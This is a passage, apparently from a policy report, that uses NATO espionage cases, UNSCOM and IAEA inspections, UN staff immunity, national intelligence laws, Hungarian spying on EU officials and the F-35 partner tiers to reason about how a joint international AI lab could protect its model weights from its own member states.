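Britain had planned to try Tyner first. The United States then asked for him, asserting primary jurisdiction under NATO's agreement on troops stationed abroad (Nieberg, *Army lieutenant colonel arrested in UK over allegedly spying for Russia*, 2026). The American military had custody of him by 17 November (CBS News, *American soldier accused of spying now in U.S. military custody*, 2026). The transfer may do no harm, because the two countries had investigated him together. In a lab whose members trusted each other less, a similar rule could require the host state to hand a suspected spy back to the government that sent them.

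### What NATO changed after Simm

NATO expelled two Russian diplomats in April 2009, and press reports linked the expulsions to the Simm case. The Estonian Security Police wrote that much work would have to be reassessed or rebuilt, including security systems and how offices handled information. NATO's damage report is classified, so outsiders know little about what else the alliance did.

The 2020 directive, which came out of a comprehensive review of security policy that NATO had begun by 2015, still leaves each member state to investigate and clear its own nationals. NATO bodies must also report concerns about a cleared person to the relevant security authority. That usually makes sense, but in 2005 a warning about Simm sent to Estonia's national security authority would have gone to Simm's own office.

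### Originator control and smaller circles

Members also protect what they share through originator control, which gives the state that supplies a document a say over where it goes next. Other members may share it within NATO with cleared people who need it for their work, but they need the originator's consent to pass it to an outside country or lower its classification. This lets a government share a report and keep legal control over the copies. However, the rule restrains only people who follow it, and it did not slow Simm down.

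Keeping the most sensitive material within a smaller group gives more protection against a spy. NATO handles nuclear policy in its Nuclear Planning Group, to which every member except France belongs. A 1964 agreement covers American and British atomic information, which is marked ATOMAL and has its own access rules. The United States gives allies what they need to plan, train and equip aircraft for American nuclear bombs, but it keeps the bombs in its own custody in peacetime. Only Britain exchanges weapon designs with the United States on a large scale, under a separate 1958 agreement. Portugal stayed in NATO when communists entered its government in 1974, but the allies kept it out of nuclear discussions.

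A joint lab could copy parts of this by confining some methods to a few members or suspending a member's access without expelling it. Weights are harder to share in part. An ally can use a nuclear-capable aircraft without knowing how the warhead works, but half of a weights file is of little use to anyone who wants to run the model. If a member with a complete copy promised never to pass it on, the others would have trouble telling whether it had kept the promise.

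### Leaks that an alliance can live with

NATO carried on after each of these cases, and no member lost its place over one. One possible explanation is that most of what members share at NATO is incomplete or soon goes out of date. Staffs rewrite war plans, change codes and move units, so a document from 1980 was little guide to NATO's position in 1989. Rupp's employers needed a steady supply because the documents he had already delivered went out of date. Simm's betrayals did lasting damage to Estonia's defences, but the Security Police expected that several years of work and money would repair it.

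This explanation has limits. Nobody can make a betrayed agent's name secret again. The plans Rupp handed over were current at the time, and a war in the 1980s could have made the leak disastrous. NATO survived his spying partly because no such war came. Members may also have tolerated the leaks because leaving the alliance would have been more dangerous.

Rupp needed more than a decade to deliver his 1,047 documents, but a thief with a fast connection could copy all of a model's weights within hours. Catching a NATO spy after ten years at least prevents further leaks. Catching a weight thief that late would achieve almost nothing, unless the thief was still taking newer models.

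Weights go out of date in one sense, because labs train better models, so a member that mainly fears losing an economic lead might come to see a stolen model much as NATO sees an old war plan. But the stolen copy can still do everything it could before, and if it can help someone build a weapon, the release of a better model does not make it any safer.

Research methods resemble the secrets NATO has often lost more than model weights do. They leak in pieces and lose value as research moves on, although an insider like Rupp could keep a rival up to date for years. A joint lab might therefore accept national clearances for most of its research staff. For the few people who can access the weights, it would need checks that do not depend on a single member state's assurance, and technical barriers that still work when vetting has failed.

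## UNSCOM and the IAEA: intelligence services inside inspection bodies

The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War. National intelligence services worked inside it during the 1990s. Unlike Simm and Rupp, who broke the rules of the organisation whose secrets they handled, these services had the chairman's permission, because UNSCOM could not do its job without them. A joint AI lab could end up in a similar position to UNSCOM if it asked its members' intelligence services to help it catch spies or cheats.

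### Why UNSCOM needed help

The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The Security Council gave the nuclear part to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. UNSCOM was responsible for the rest. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led it until 1997, expected to finish in six months. In the oral history interview *Rolf Ekeus* (Ekeus and Krasno, 1998), he explained that everyone assumed Iraq would disarm because it could then export oil again.

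Iraq hid weapons from inspectors, at first declaring only about half of its chemical weapons and a third of its ballistic missiles, according to *Disarming Iraq?* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2004), a study that draws on interviews with former inspectors. Inspectors who saw only what Iraq declared would learn little. Before the war, the IAEA had visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and, according to Ekéus, given the country high marks, while Iraq ran a large nuclear weapons programme elsewhere.

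UNSCOM's chairman had the power to send teams to undeclared sites. He needed satellite photographs, defectors' accounts and intercepted messages to choose them, and only governments could supply most of these. According to TIME, UNSCOM never had its own intelligence section. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane with a crew and gave it satellite pictures, and at least 40 other countries contributed in some way. Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, called UNSCOM an international intelligence service, the first of its kind and perhaps the last.

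UNSCOM also borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, partly because few people outside governments can recognise a nerve-agent plant. Some came from intelligence services, and Russia sent a senior KGB officer. Lynch (1999) reported in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* that inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to reveal their findings to their own governments. UNSCOM could do little to enforce this. According to the NZ Herald, Åke Sellström, a Swedish former inspector, recalled a colleague who made too many copies of documents and others who visited their embassies at night against the rules. He thought some of them were probably spying but did not claim to have proof.

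### From backpack scanners to a remote listening post

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons. The security units that moved weapons parts and papers to hide them from inspectors also guarded President Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone listening for information about hidden missiles would therefore also hear about the president's security.

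*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) draws on accounts from American and UN officials to describe how UNSCOM came to eavesdrop on Iraq. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine working as an inspector, went to Israel and asked its intelligence service for radio scanners and recorders. Ekéus approved the first eavesdropping missions in 1996. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding and translation. Some recordings caught Iraqis warning a site that inspectors were on their way. UNSCOM received the translations too late to act on these warnings, but the recordings helped it understand how Iraq hid things.

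Ekéus told Security Council members in early 1997 that this work might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. UNSCOM still ran the operation, though it already relied on national services to tell it what the recordings contained.

By the end of 1997 Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, feared that Iraqi guards would catch an inspector with the equipment. British analysts were tired of listening to thousands of hours of conversation, 99% of it useless. The United States offered to solve both problems. In March 1998 American military intelligence officers entered Baghdad as members of UNSCOM and hid automatic monitors. The monitors sent signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, whose computers searched them for key words.

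Under the new system, Washington let only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see the intercepts. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones. The United States passed on what it considered relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, including material that might help it destabilise Saddam's government. UNSCOM could not check this selection independently, although American officials once arranged for it to inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters.

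In March 1999 the Washington Post reported a second operation, which UNSCOM had not approved. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to Baghdad. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that they hid antennas in the equipment to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the technicians were intelligence officers, and that at least two other people the United States lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA. Ekéus and Butler denied knowing about the operation.

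The approved operation is the more useful warning for a joint lab, because each step solved a real problem. A lab might let one member monitor its computer network because that member has the best analysts. That member would then see everyone's traffic first and decide what to tell the others.

### Four accounts of the same operation

The people involved disagreed about who had controlled the approved eavesdropping and whether it amounted to spying for the United States. Their statements date from January 1999, except for a later remark by Ekéus. That remark comes from a letter in *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (Aldouri, 2002). Aldouri, Iraq's ambassador to the UN, was summarising a Swedish radio interview and had an obvious interest in how it sounded.

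| Who | Before March 1998 | After March 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ritter | UNSCOM ran the operation and threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety | The United States forced its way in, took all the data and gave nothing back |
| Ekéus | UN inspectors controlled it, and he accepted American help in order to find weapons | He had left by then. In 2002, according to Aldouri, he said the United States had placed spies in UNSCOM as experts |
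| Butler | UN resolutions allowed UNSCOM to accept help from any member state | He never handed the operation to the Americans, and UNSCOM never spied for anyone |
| US government | It was helping UNSCOM find weapons, as UN resolutions asked | UNSCOM received everything relevant, and any other information was a by-product |

Ritter and the US government contradict each other less than they seem to. American officials said they had cut off only Ritter, not the rest of UNSCOM, so he could have received nothing while Butler and Duelfer still saw the intercepts. They cited his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had given Israel classified information. Ritter's version warrants some caution because he had resigned in anger in August 1998 and had a book coming out.

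Butler's denial is harder to reconcile with American officials' confirmation that the United States took control of the eavesdropping and kept some of the results. The American position also shifted. On 6 January a State Department spokesman denied that the United States had worked with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999) pointed out in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that this left open whether information gathered for another purpose had turned out to be useful. The next day, officials conceded that they had kept some of the information.

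It is unclear how much the United States gained. During a four-day bombing campaign in December 1998, American and British forces hit several of the organisations that UNSCOM had been listening to, as well as the home of the man who ran both the concealment effort and Saddam's personal security. Officials told TIME that the hidden monitors had recorded details about possible targets but had helped "only moderately". No one has shown publicly that the intercepts were used to choose the targets.

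### The end of UNSCOM

Iraq had already shut the inspectors out before the reports appeared. It banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, and UNSCOM's staff left just before the December bombing. But the scandal made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition.

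The Security Council was already divided before the spying reports. The United States and Britain wanted Iraq to disarm completely before the Council lifted sanctions, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift them and rely on monitoring. The reports strengthened the case of UNSCOM's critics.

Iraq's distrust probably did more damage. Saddam may have obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s mainly to protect himself, since information about how his bodyguards worked could help someone kill him. If so, the eavesdropping gave Iraq a reason to hide things unrelated to weapons, and the inspectors took the hiding as evidence that Iraq still had weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no large stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

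In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible and collect information only for the purposes the Security Council had set. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff would be international civil servants, legally barred from taking instructions from any government. Hans Blix, its chairman, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that they get none in return.

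UNMOVIC put its inspectors on the UN payroll to make them less dependent on their home governments, but it had little time to show whether this worked. Its inspectors entered Iraq on 27 November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM left, and withdrew on 18 March 2003, ahead of the invasion. The policy also made it harder to borrow a government's best missile engineer for a month, and an inspector paid by the UN could still secretly pass information to their home government.

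### The IAEA's rules for inspectors and secrets

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for decades, mostly with the consent of the states involved, and its standard safeguards agreement protects those states' information in several ways. The agency must guard commercial and industrial secrets. It may not pass what it learns to other governments, except that it may give its Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states, specific information the Board needs for its work. A state can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on its own premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna. This is an early form of managed access, in which inspectors check an agreed fact while the state shields other secrets.

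States can refuse particular IAEA inspectors. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency sends the state each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications. The state has 30 days to accept or reject the candidate, and can withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to its Board. A state can use this rule to keep out suspected spies, but also to remove effective inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran.

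The IAEA became more willing to use governments' intelligence after its failure in Iraq. Ekéus recalled that its officials had at first presumed Iraq innocent until proven guilty, while he took the opposite view. He also recalled that IAEA teams found the hidden nuclear programme by following leads from governments. In February 1993 the agency showed its Board American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the Board demanded access. North Korea objected that the agency was acting on an enemy's intelligence. The next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

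A joint lab's inspectors would face the same choice about whether to accept intelligence from members. Without it, they might see only what the inspected member chose to declare. But if they accepted it, the inspected member could accuse them of working for its rivals, and the member supplying it could withhold or distort evidence.

### Iran's accusations

Shortly before Iran accused the IAEA of leaking in 2025, the agency accused Iran of taking its secrets. A confidential report circulated on 31 May said the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents several years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Knowing what inspectors suspect would help a state prepare its answers.

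In June, Iranian media published documents that they claimed proved Grossi had coordinated with Israel and the agency had passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel. Iran also alleged that he had shared the names of its nuclear scientists, according to Fair Observer. The documents do not appear to support such serious charges. One seems to be a planning memo for a university panel discussion, according to *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* in Ynet, an Israeli outlet that is hardly neutral.

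Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States later joined. Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Of the 223 lawmakers present, 221 supported it, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. Lawmakers accused the agency of supplying intelligence that had helped the attackers. The law banned new cameras, inspectors' visits and reporting, and left decisions about future cooperation to Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Inspectors left the country on 4 July, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*.

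Later that month a senior lawmaker claimed that guards kept finding microchips in inspectors' shoes (Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025)). Nobody outside Iran appears to have confirmed this. Separately, Iran withdrew its acceptance of two inspectors who had taken documents from Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, back to Vienna. The agency admitted that removing the documents was an "error" but said there had been no breach of confidentiality.

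Iran later let inspectors visit nearly all its undamaged nuclear facilities at least once, according to a February 2026 IAEA report described by the Sentinel Colorado. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. In November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies. The IAEA did not immediately respond, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

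But Iran told the agency that it was refusing access mainly because the American president kept threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That complaint has some force, since inspectors and agency staff are among the people who might have such information to sell. Grossi maintains that Iran is legally obliged to grant access, and the agency has proposed gradual steps towards the inspectors' return.

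As of late November, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only facility they had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency normally checks highly enriched uranium every month, but it has been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of near-weapons-grade material since June 2025. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

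The bombing explains the loss of access better than the alleged leaks do, but Iran still has grounds to doubt that the agency will keep its information secret. Journalists regularly obtain the agency's confidential reports on the day it circulates them, and the United States and Israel can read them without spying because they are members. A joint lab that sent detailed inspection reports to every member would also be giving them to every member's intelligence service. Its inspectors might do better to report only whether a member had passed an agreed test.

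### Russia and the chemical weapons watchdog

A member state that receives an inspection body's reports may still want the material behind them. In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers tried to break into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Russia is a member of the OPCW and had a seat on its executive council at the time.

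The officers arrived on diplomatic passports on 10 April, according to the Dutch government. On 13 April they parked a hired car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, with Wi-Fi interception equipment in the boot. Dutch military intelligence stopped them, seized the equipment and put them on a flight home. The Dutch government made the case public in October. Russia denied any wrongdoing and called the trip routine.

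The OPCW was investigating the nerve agent used in Britain against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and a suspected chemical attack in Douma by Russia's ally Syria. Both investigations mattered to Moscow. The OPCW sends samples to outside laboratories and does not tell its members which ones. The four officers had train tickets to Switzerland, and Dutch officials believed the officers' next target was a laboratory in Spiez that tests samples for the OPCW.

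The day after the Dutch expelled the Russians behind the failed operation in The Hague, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly quoted what he described as the Spiez laboratory's confidential findings on the Skripal samples. He said the laboratory had found a different chemical, one that Western countries had possessed. The OPCW replied that this chemical came from a control sample it had added to test the laboratory's work. How Lavrov got the information is still unknown, but the failed operation cannot have been Russia's only source.

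The Netherlands, which hosts the OPCW, caught the team because it had a capable counterintelligence service and did not want the OPCW's files stolen. A joint AI lab would also need its host state to watch for spies from other members, but it could not count on the same protection if the host state itself wanted the weights.

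## International civil servants and the laws of their home states

A joint AI lab could make its researchers international civil servants, as the UN did with UNMOVIC's inspectors. But the researchers would still be citizens of the lab's member states, and a home state could arrest a researcher during a family visit or put pressure on relatives who still live there.

### Article 100 and immunity for official acts

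Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to "seek or receive instructions from any government", and member states agree not to try to influence them.

The article sets no penalty for a government that breaks its promise. A United Nations review of practice in the late 1980s shows that the organisation could be strict with its own employees. The Secretary-General censured one employee in writing for giving colleagues an unofficial draft of a government's proposal without saying where it came from. UN lawyers advised that another could accept France's Legion of Honour only after leaving the UN. But the tribunal that heard staff disputes had no power to rule on whether a member state had broken the law.

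Under a 1946 convention, UN officials also have functional immunity, which protects them from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say, write or do as part of their job. Only the most senior officials have the fuller immunity of diplomats, and the Secretary-General can waive either kind.

Functional immunity does not cover private conduct, so a government that wants to detain an employee can accuse them of tax evasion, bribery or spying in their own time. The police will usually have detained the person before anyone argues about whether the charge concerns official work. In the 1980s the UN Secretary-General complained that arrests and detentions of staff were increasing. Under one proposal, governments would let a UN security official see a detained colleague within 24 hours and would explain the arrest within 48. The convention helps dependants who live with an official abroad, mainly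 by exempting them from immigration restrictions, but it does not protect an official's parents at home from the police.

Host states can negotiate exceptions too. The convention exempts UN officials from national service, but Iraq's agreement to host the UN commission for Western Asia left Iraqi citizens out of the exemption. When an Iraqi official at the commission faced conscription in 1987, the UN's lawyers concluded that the UN seemed to have no legal ground to object. A state hosting an AI lab might ask for a similar exception covering its citizens' duties to its intelligence services.

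### Laws that can compel help

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the usual example of a law that could make employees spy. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. American and British laws are narrower, but they also let the government compel help in secret.

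| | China | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main laws | National Intelligence Law (2017) | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978); laws allowing national security letters | Investigatory Powers Act (2016); Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act (2000) |
| Who must help | Any organisation or citizen | People and companies that can assist with surveillance or hold certain records | Mainly communications companies; anyone who holds an encryption key |
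| What they must do | Give support, which the law does not define | Help with surveillance or hand over particular kinds of records | Help with interception, change their systems, or supply a key or readable data |
| Role of judges | The law requires no court approval | A judge approves surveillance of individual targets; the FBI issues national security letters itself, but recipients can challenge them | A minister and a judicial commissioner approve most demands on companies; a judge or minister usually authorises demands for keys |
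| Secrecy | Helpers must keep what they learn secret | The government can forbid recipients to disclose a demand | The government can forbid recipients to disclose a demand |

Lawyers disagree about how far the Chinese law reaches. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei gave the American communications regulator a Chinese law firm's opinion that the law did not oblige manufacturers to plant backdoors. Defenders of this narrow reading point to the words "in accordance with the law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little, because Chinese courts would not stop the government from getting what it wanted. The law also lets intelligence agencies work abroad and sets no explicit territorial limit on citizens' duties.

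Clarke's argument seems safer for a lab to plan around. It also makes the 2017 law less important than people often suppose, because a government its courts cannot restrain could demand help even without Article 7.

British and American courts sometimes rule against the government, which is a real difference from China, but both governments have powers that could matter a great deal to a lab on their soil. In early 2025 the press reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud data, and Apple then withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users. In 2024 Congress widened the range of businesses that the American government can compel to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad, under a programme that needs no separate court order for each target. An American or British order would probably go to the company running a lab's network, while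 a Chinese demand could go to any Chinese citizen on the staff. A lab therefore has to worry about American and British law when it chooses a site, and about Chinese law when it assigns people to jobs.

### American loyalty checks at the UN

The United States, which hosts the UN's headquarters, openly screened UN staff for more than 30 years. In 1952 a Senate committee questioned American employees about membership of the Communist Party. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

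The Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, asked three jurists for advice. *U.N. Judgment Day*, an article in the CIA's archive, summarises their conclusions from a New York Times report. They thought the host state could insist that the UN employ nobody on its territory whom it considered disloyal, and that Lie should dismiss anyone who refused to answer. Their advice covered foreigners as well as Americans but exempted citizens of Soviet-bloc countries, who could keep their jobs even if they were communists.

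In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to. The programme covered more than 3,000 people in its early years. The amended order, published by the Office of the Federal Register, required a full FBI investigation if the first checks found anything damaging. The FBI's report went to a Loyalty Board, which gave an opinion on the person's loyalty to the United States, as *Hinton v. Devine* (E.D. Pa. 1986) explains. The opinion was advisory, but an organisation that ignored it would be defying its host and largest funder.

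Eleven of the dismissed Americans took their cases to the UN's staff tribunal and won compensation, but they did not get their jobs back. The Press' *Dismissals by UN* (1954) put the awards at nearly £64,000. The United States argued that the General Assembly could refuse to pay them, but in July 1954 the International Court of Justice disagreed by nine votes to three.

American judges eventually ended the screening. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that the order violated the free-speech rights of Americans applying to the World Health Organization. According to *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (Roy, 2017), the Pennsylvania court declared the programme unconstitutional on 8 April 1986 and issued an injunction. Both rulings rested on the First Amendment. Article 100 had been in force throughout, and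 a state without such a protection in its constitution, or without judges willing to apply it, could have kept screening indefinitely.

### Vladimir Yakimetz and Soviet secondment

The Soviet Union kept control of its UN staff through secondment. Nearly all of them had fixed-term contracts and a government career to return to. American intelligence agencies estimated in the mid-1980s that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers.

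Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator who had become a programme officer at the UN, applied for asylum in the United States in February 1983 and resigned from his Soviet government post. He had worked for more than five years under his current UN appointment, and staff with five years of good service were entitled to "every reasonable consideration" for a career post. The UN barred him from its headquarters and let his contract expire that December. He argued that officials had wrongly believed they could not keep him without Soviet consent.

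The staff tribunal rejected Yakimetz's claim, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice let the decision stand. Three judges dissented, finding that the Secretary-General had never given him reasonable consideration.

The court's majority did correct one of the tribunal's remarks. The tribunal had cited a "widely held belief" that people who broke with their own country no longer qualified for UN employment. The court traced this to comments by a few delegates in 1953 that the General Assembly had never adopted. A secondee could therefore legally break with their government and stay at the UN. But Yakimetz still lost his job, and that would probably matter more than the legal principle to a secondee at an AI lab considering refusing an order from home.

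### Meng Hongwei's disappearance

Meng Hongwei became president of Interpol, the international police organisation, in 2016 while serving as China's vice-minister of public security. In late September 2018 he flew from France to China and disappeared. His wife, who had stayed in France, said his last message was a picture of a knife. On 7 October Chinese authorities announced that he was under investigation. Interpol received his resignation the same day, accepted it and began arranging to replace him.

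In January 2020 a Chinese court sentenced Meng to 13 and a half years in prison for taking bribes. His wife calls the case political. No public evidence shows that China wanted Interpol's secrets from him or used the National Intelligence Law. He was also an unusual international official, because Interpol's presidency is a part-time elected post and he had kept his job in the Chinese government.

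Interpol lost its president, Meng Hongwei, within two weeks of his disappearance and could do nothing to help him. France gave his wife and sons asylum in 2019, but this did not help him either. A lab's chief scientist could disappear in the same way, and interrogators would have plenty of time to extract valuable tacit knowledge.

### Hungarian intelligence in Brussels

In October 2025 the journalists Panyi, Bové and colleagues (2025) reported in *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán’s Secret Brussels Spy Network* that Hungary's foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit Hungarians working for the European Union. They based their account on interviews with more than a dozen insiders. According to their sources, the service profiled every Hungarian at the European Commission who might be useful, drawing partly on state databases. Officers posing as diplomats then approached some of them.

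An officer the journalists call V. met one Commission official in parks over about two years. He eventually asked the official to sign a recruitment paper and offered funding for an organisation the official cared about, but the official refused. In early 2014 another official travelled to Budapest for what he thought was a meeting at the foreign ministry. The meeting moved to a café in a shopping mall, where a lone officer asked him for internal Commission documents. "We're both Hungarians, working for the same goal," the officer said, and the official left. Other officials said that officers had told them what to change in draft Commission reports.

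A third officer, E., spent months asking Hungarian officials about their contacts. The service then placed E. on secondment as a "national expert" in a counterintelligence unit of an EU security department. Two Hungarian officials recognised the name and wrote to warn the department. A staff member replied that the matter was not serious and that the secondment would end within days. One of the two officials believed that E. had been able to see the whole personnel database.

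The vetting system also helped the spies. EU staff who need classified papers have to pass a security check in their home country, much as NATO staff do. A Commission official told Panyi and colleagues that this "practically paints a target" on these staff, because a hostile home intelligence service learns which of its citizens handle the most sensitive work.

The Commission's own inquiry confirmed much of this. Its April 2026 report found that Hungary had posted intelligence officers to its EU mission between 2013 and 2016 and that they had sought detailed information from Hungarian officials (Telex, *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes*, 2026). The inquiry could not hold anyone other than the officers responsible, including Olivér Várhelyi, who ran the mission from 2015 to 2019 and is now a European commissioner. He says he knew nothing about the operation.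 In May a Commission spokesman said there was no evidence of any successful recruitment (Zsiros, *EU clears Hungary’s Várhelyi in Brussels spying probe*, 2026).

That finding is only mildly reassuring. The Commission acknowledged that it had limited tools and was investigating events about ten years old. The journalists could not say how many people the service had recruited, but one of their sources said V.'s carelessness had blown the cover of secret collaborators. The Commission believes the spying stopped in 2016, but the journalists' sources describe meetings and V.'s exposure in 2017. A joint lab investigating its own members would have similar difficulties, since it could not search an embassy or question a diplomat without the consent of the state they represent.

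### What a lab's treaty could change

Permanent contracts would weaken a government's hold over staff who expect to return to its service. Yakimetz would have been much safer with one. The Commission officials who rejected Hungary's approaches may have found it easier to do so because Hungary did not control their careers, though they did not say so. But a permanent contract does not prevent approaches, and governments might refuse to give up their best researchers for good. Long contracts with a generous payment at the end would be a reasonable compromise, provided the home state had no say in renewing them.

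The lab could also vet candidates itself by interviewing them, examining their finances and checking their references, without asking a government to judge their loyalty. It would still need the home state for police and intelligence records. It could request the same records for every employee and keep job assignments confidential, so that the requests would not reveal who worked near the weights. A determined intelligence service could still find out, but it would have to work harder than Hungary's did.

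Residence rights would let employees bring their families and stay after leaving the lab. The UN has discouraged its staff from becoming permanent residents of the country where they work, warning in an old circular that this could harm the organisation's interests. It wanted staff to remain representative of their home countries, whereas a secret lab would have more reason to loosen those ties. Even with residence rights, few researchers could bring every parent and sibling. The host state would also gain leverage over anyone whose residence it could revoke, so the treaty should require the other members' agreement before it does so.

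A ban on reporting to home governments would be hard to enforce, as UNSCOM found with its inspectors' contracts. It would also put employees in a difficult position if their own country's law required them to help its government and keep that help secret. Member states could agree to exempt lab staff from such duties, as the UN convention exempts officials from national service, but outsiders could not easily check that a government was honouring the exemption. The ban would therefore work better alongside a promise that employees who reported an approach would keep their jobs, and a security office that took the reports seriously.

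Finally, the treaty could penalise governments. In 1987 the heads of UN agencies agreed that if a state unlawfully detained an employee and the employing agency could not help, the Secretary-General would ask them to suspend everything except humanitarian work in that country. A lab could suspend a member's access to the model in the same circumstances. This penalty would be easier to apply than one for secret pressure, because an arrest is visible. It would deter a member only if the lab could manage without that member's money and computers.

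### Screening by nationality

A simpler approach would be to keep citizens of certain states away from the weights. Supporters can point to Hungarian intelligence officers in Brussels, who concentrated on Hungarian citizens because they could look them up in state databases, invite them home and appeal to their patriotism. Nationality often determines which legal duties and family ties a government can exploit.

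The UN has long rejected treating its staff differently by nationality. In the 1980s the United States restricted the travel of UN employees of certain nationalities to within 25 miles of Columbus Circle in New York. The Secretary-General refused to accept the distinction and kept sending all staff on official trips, though he reluctantly advised the restricted employees to obey the rule in their private travel. A joint lab would have a practical reason to take the same view, because a state that helped pay for a model is unlikely to accept that none of its citizens can be trusted with it.

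Critics also argue that screening by nationality does not work, since Hall, Greenglass, Koval and Seborer were all Americans and Simm was Estonian. However, the Manhattan Project and NATO did not employ Soviet or Russian citizens, so Moscow had to recruit other people. The cases show that excluding a rival's citizens is not enough to prevent leaks, but not how much more would have leaked without that exclusion.

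The drawbacks of treating national origin as a security risk are easier to see. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018, led to several failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. The department ended it in 2022 after critics said it encouraged racial profiling and drove scientists away. At the Commission, a rule against Hungarian staff would have removed the two officials who reported E.

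It would be fairer to ask every candidate, including citizens of the host state, about anything a government could use against them, such as close relatives or property under its control, or a promised job. This would still exclude more people from states that often apply such pressure. But a researcher whose family had left, or who had no wish to go back, could show that the concern did not apply.

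## The F-35: partner tiers and the refused source code

A lab that would rather not screen researchers by nationality could instead limit what each member state can see. The United States did this with the F-35, a stealth fighter. Eight allies helped pay for its development and in return got posts in the programme office, contracts for their companies and the chance to buy the aircraft early. None of them got the source code, which engineers would need to understand or change the aircraft's software.

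### What the partners' money bought

States joined at one of three levels, depending on how much they paid. *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, sets out the terms for the development phase that began in 2001.

| Level | State | Contribution | Staff in the programme office | What the state could use programme data for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
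| I | Britain | $2,056 million | 10 | Designing, making and supporting any version of the F-35 |
| II | Italy | $1,028 million | 5 | The same, for two of the three versions |
| II | Netherlands | $800 million | 3 | The same, for one version and the older F-16 |
| III | Turkey | $175 million | 1 | Work on the development project only |
| III | Australia, Canada | $150 million each | 1 each | Work on the development project only |
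| III | Denmark, Norway | $125 million each | 1 each | Work on the development project only |
| Not partners | Israel, Singapore | About $50 million each | None | Judging whether the aircraft suited them and studying how to add their own systems |

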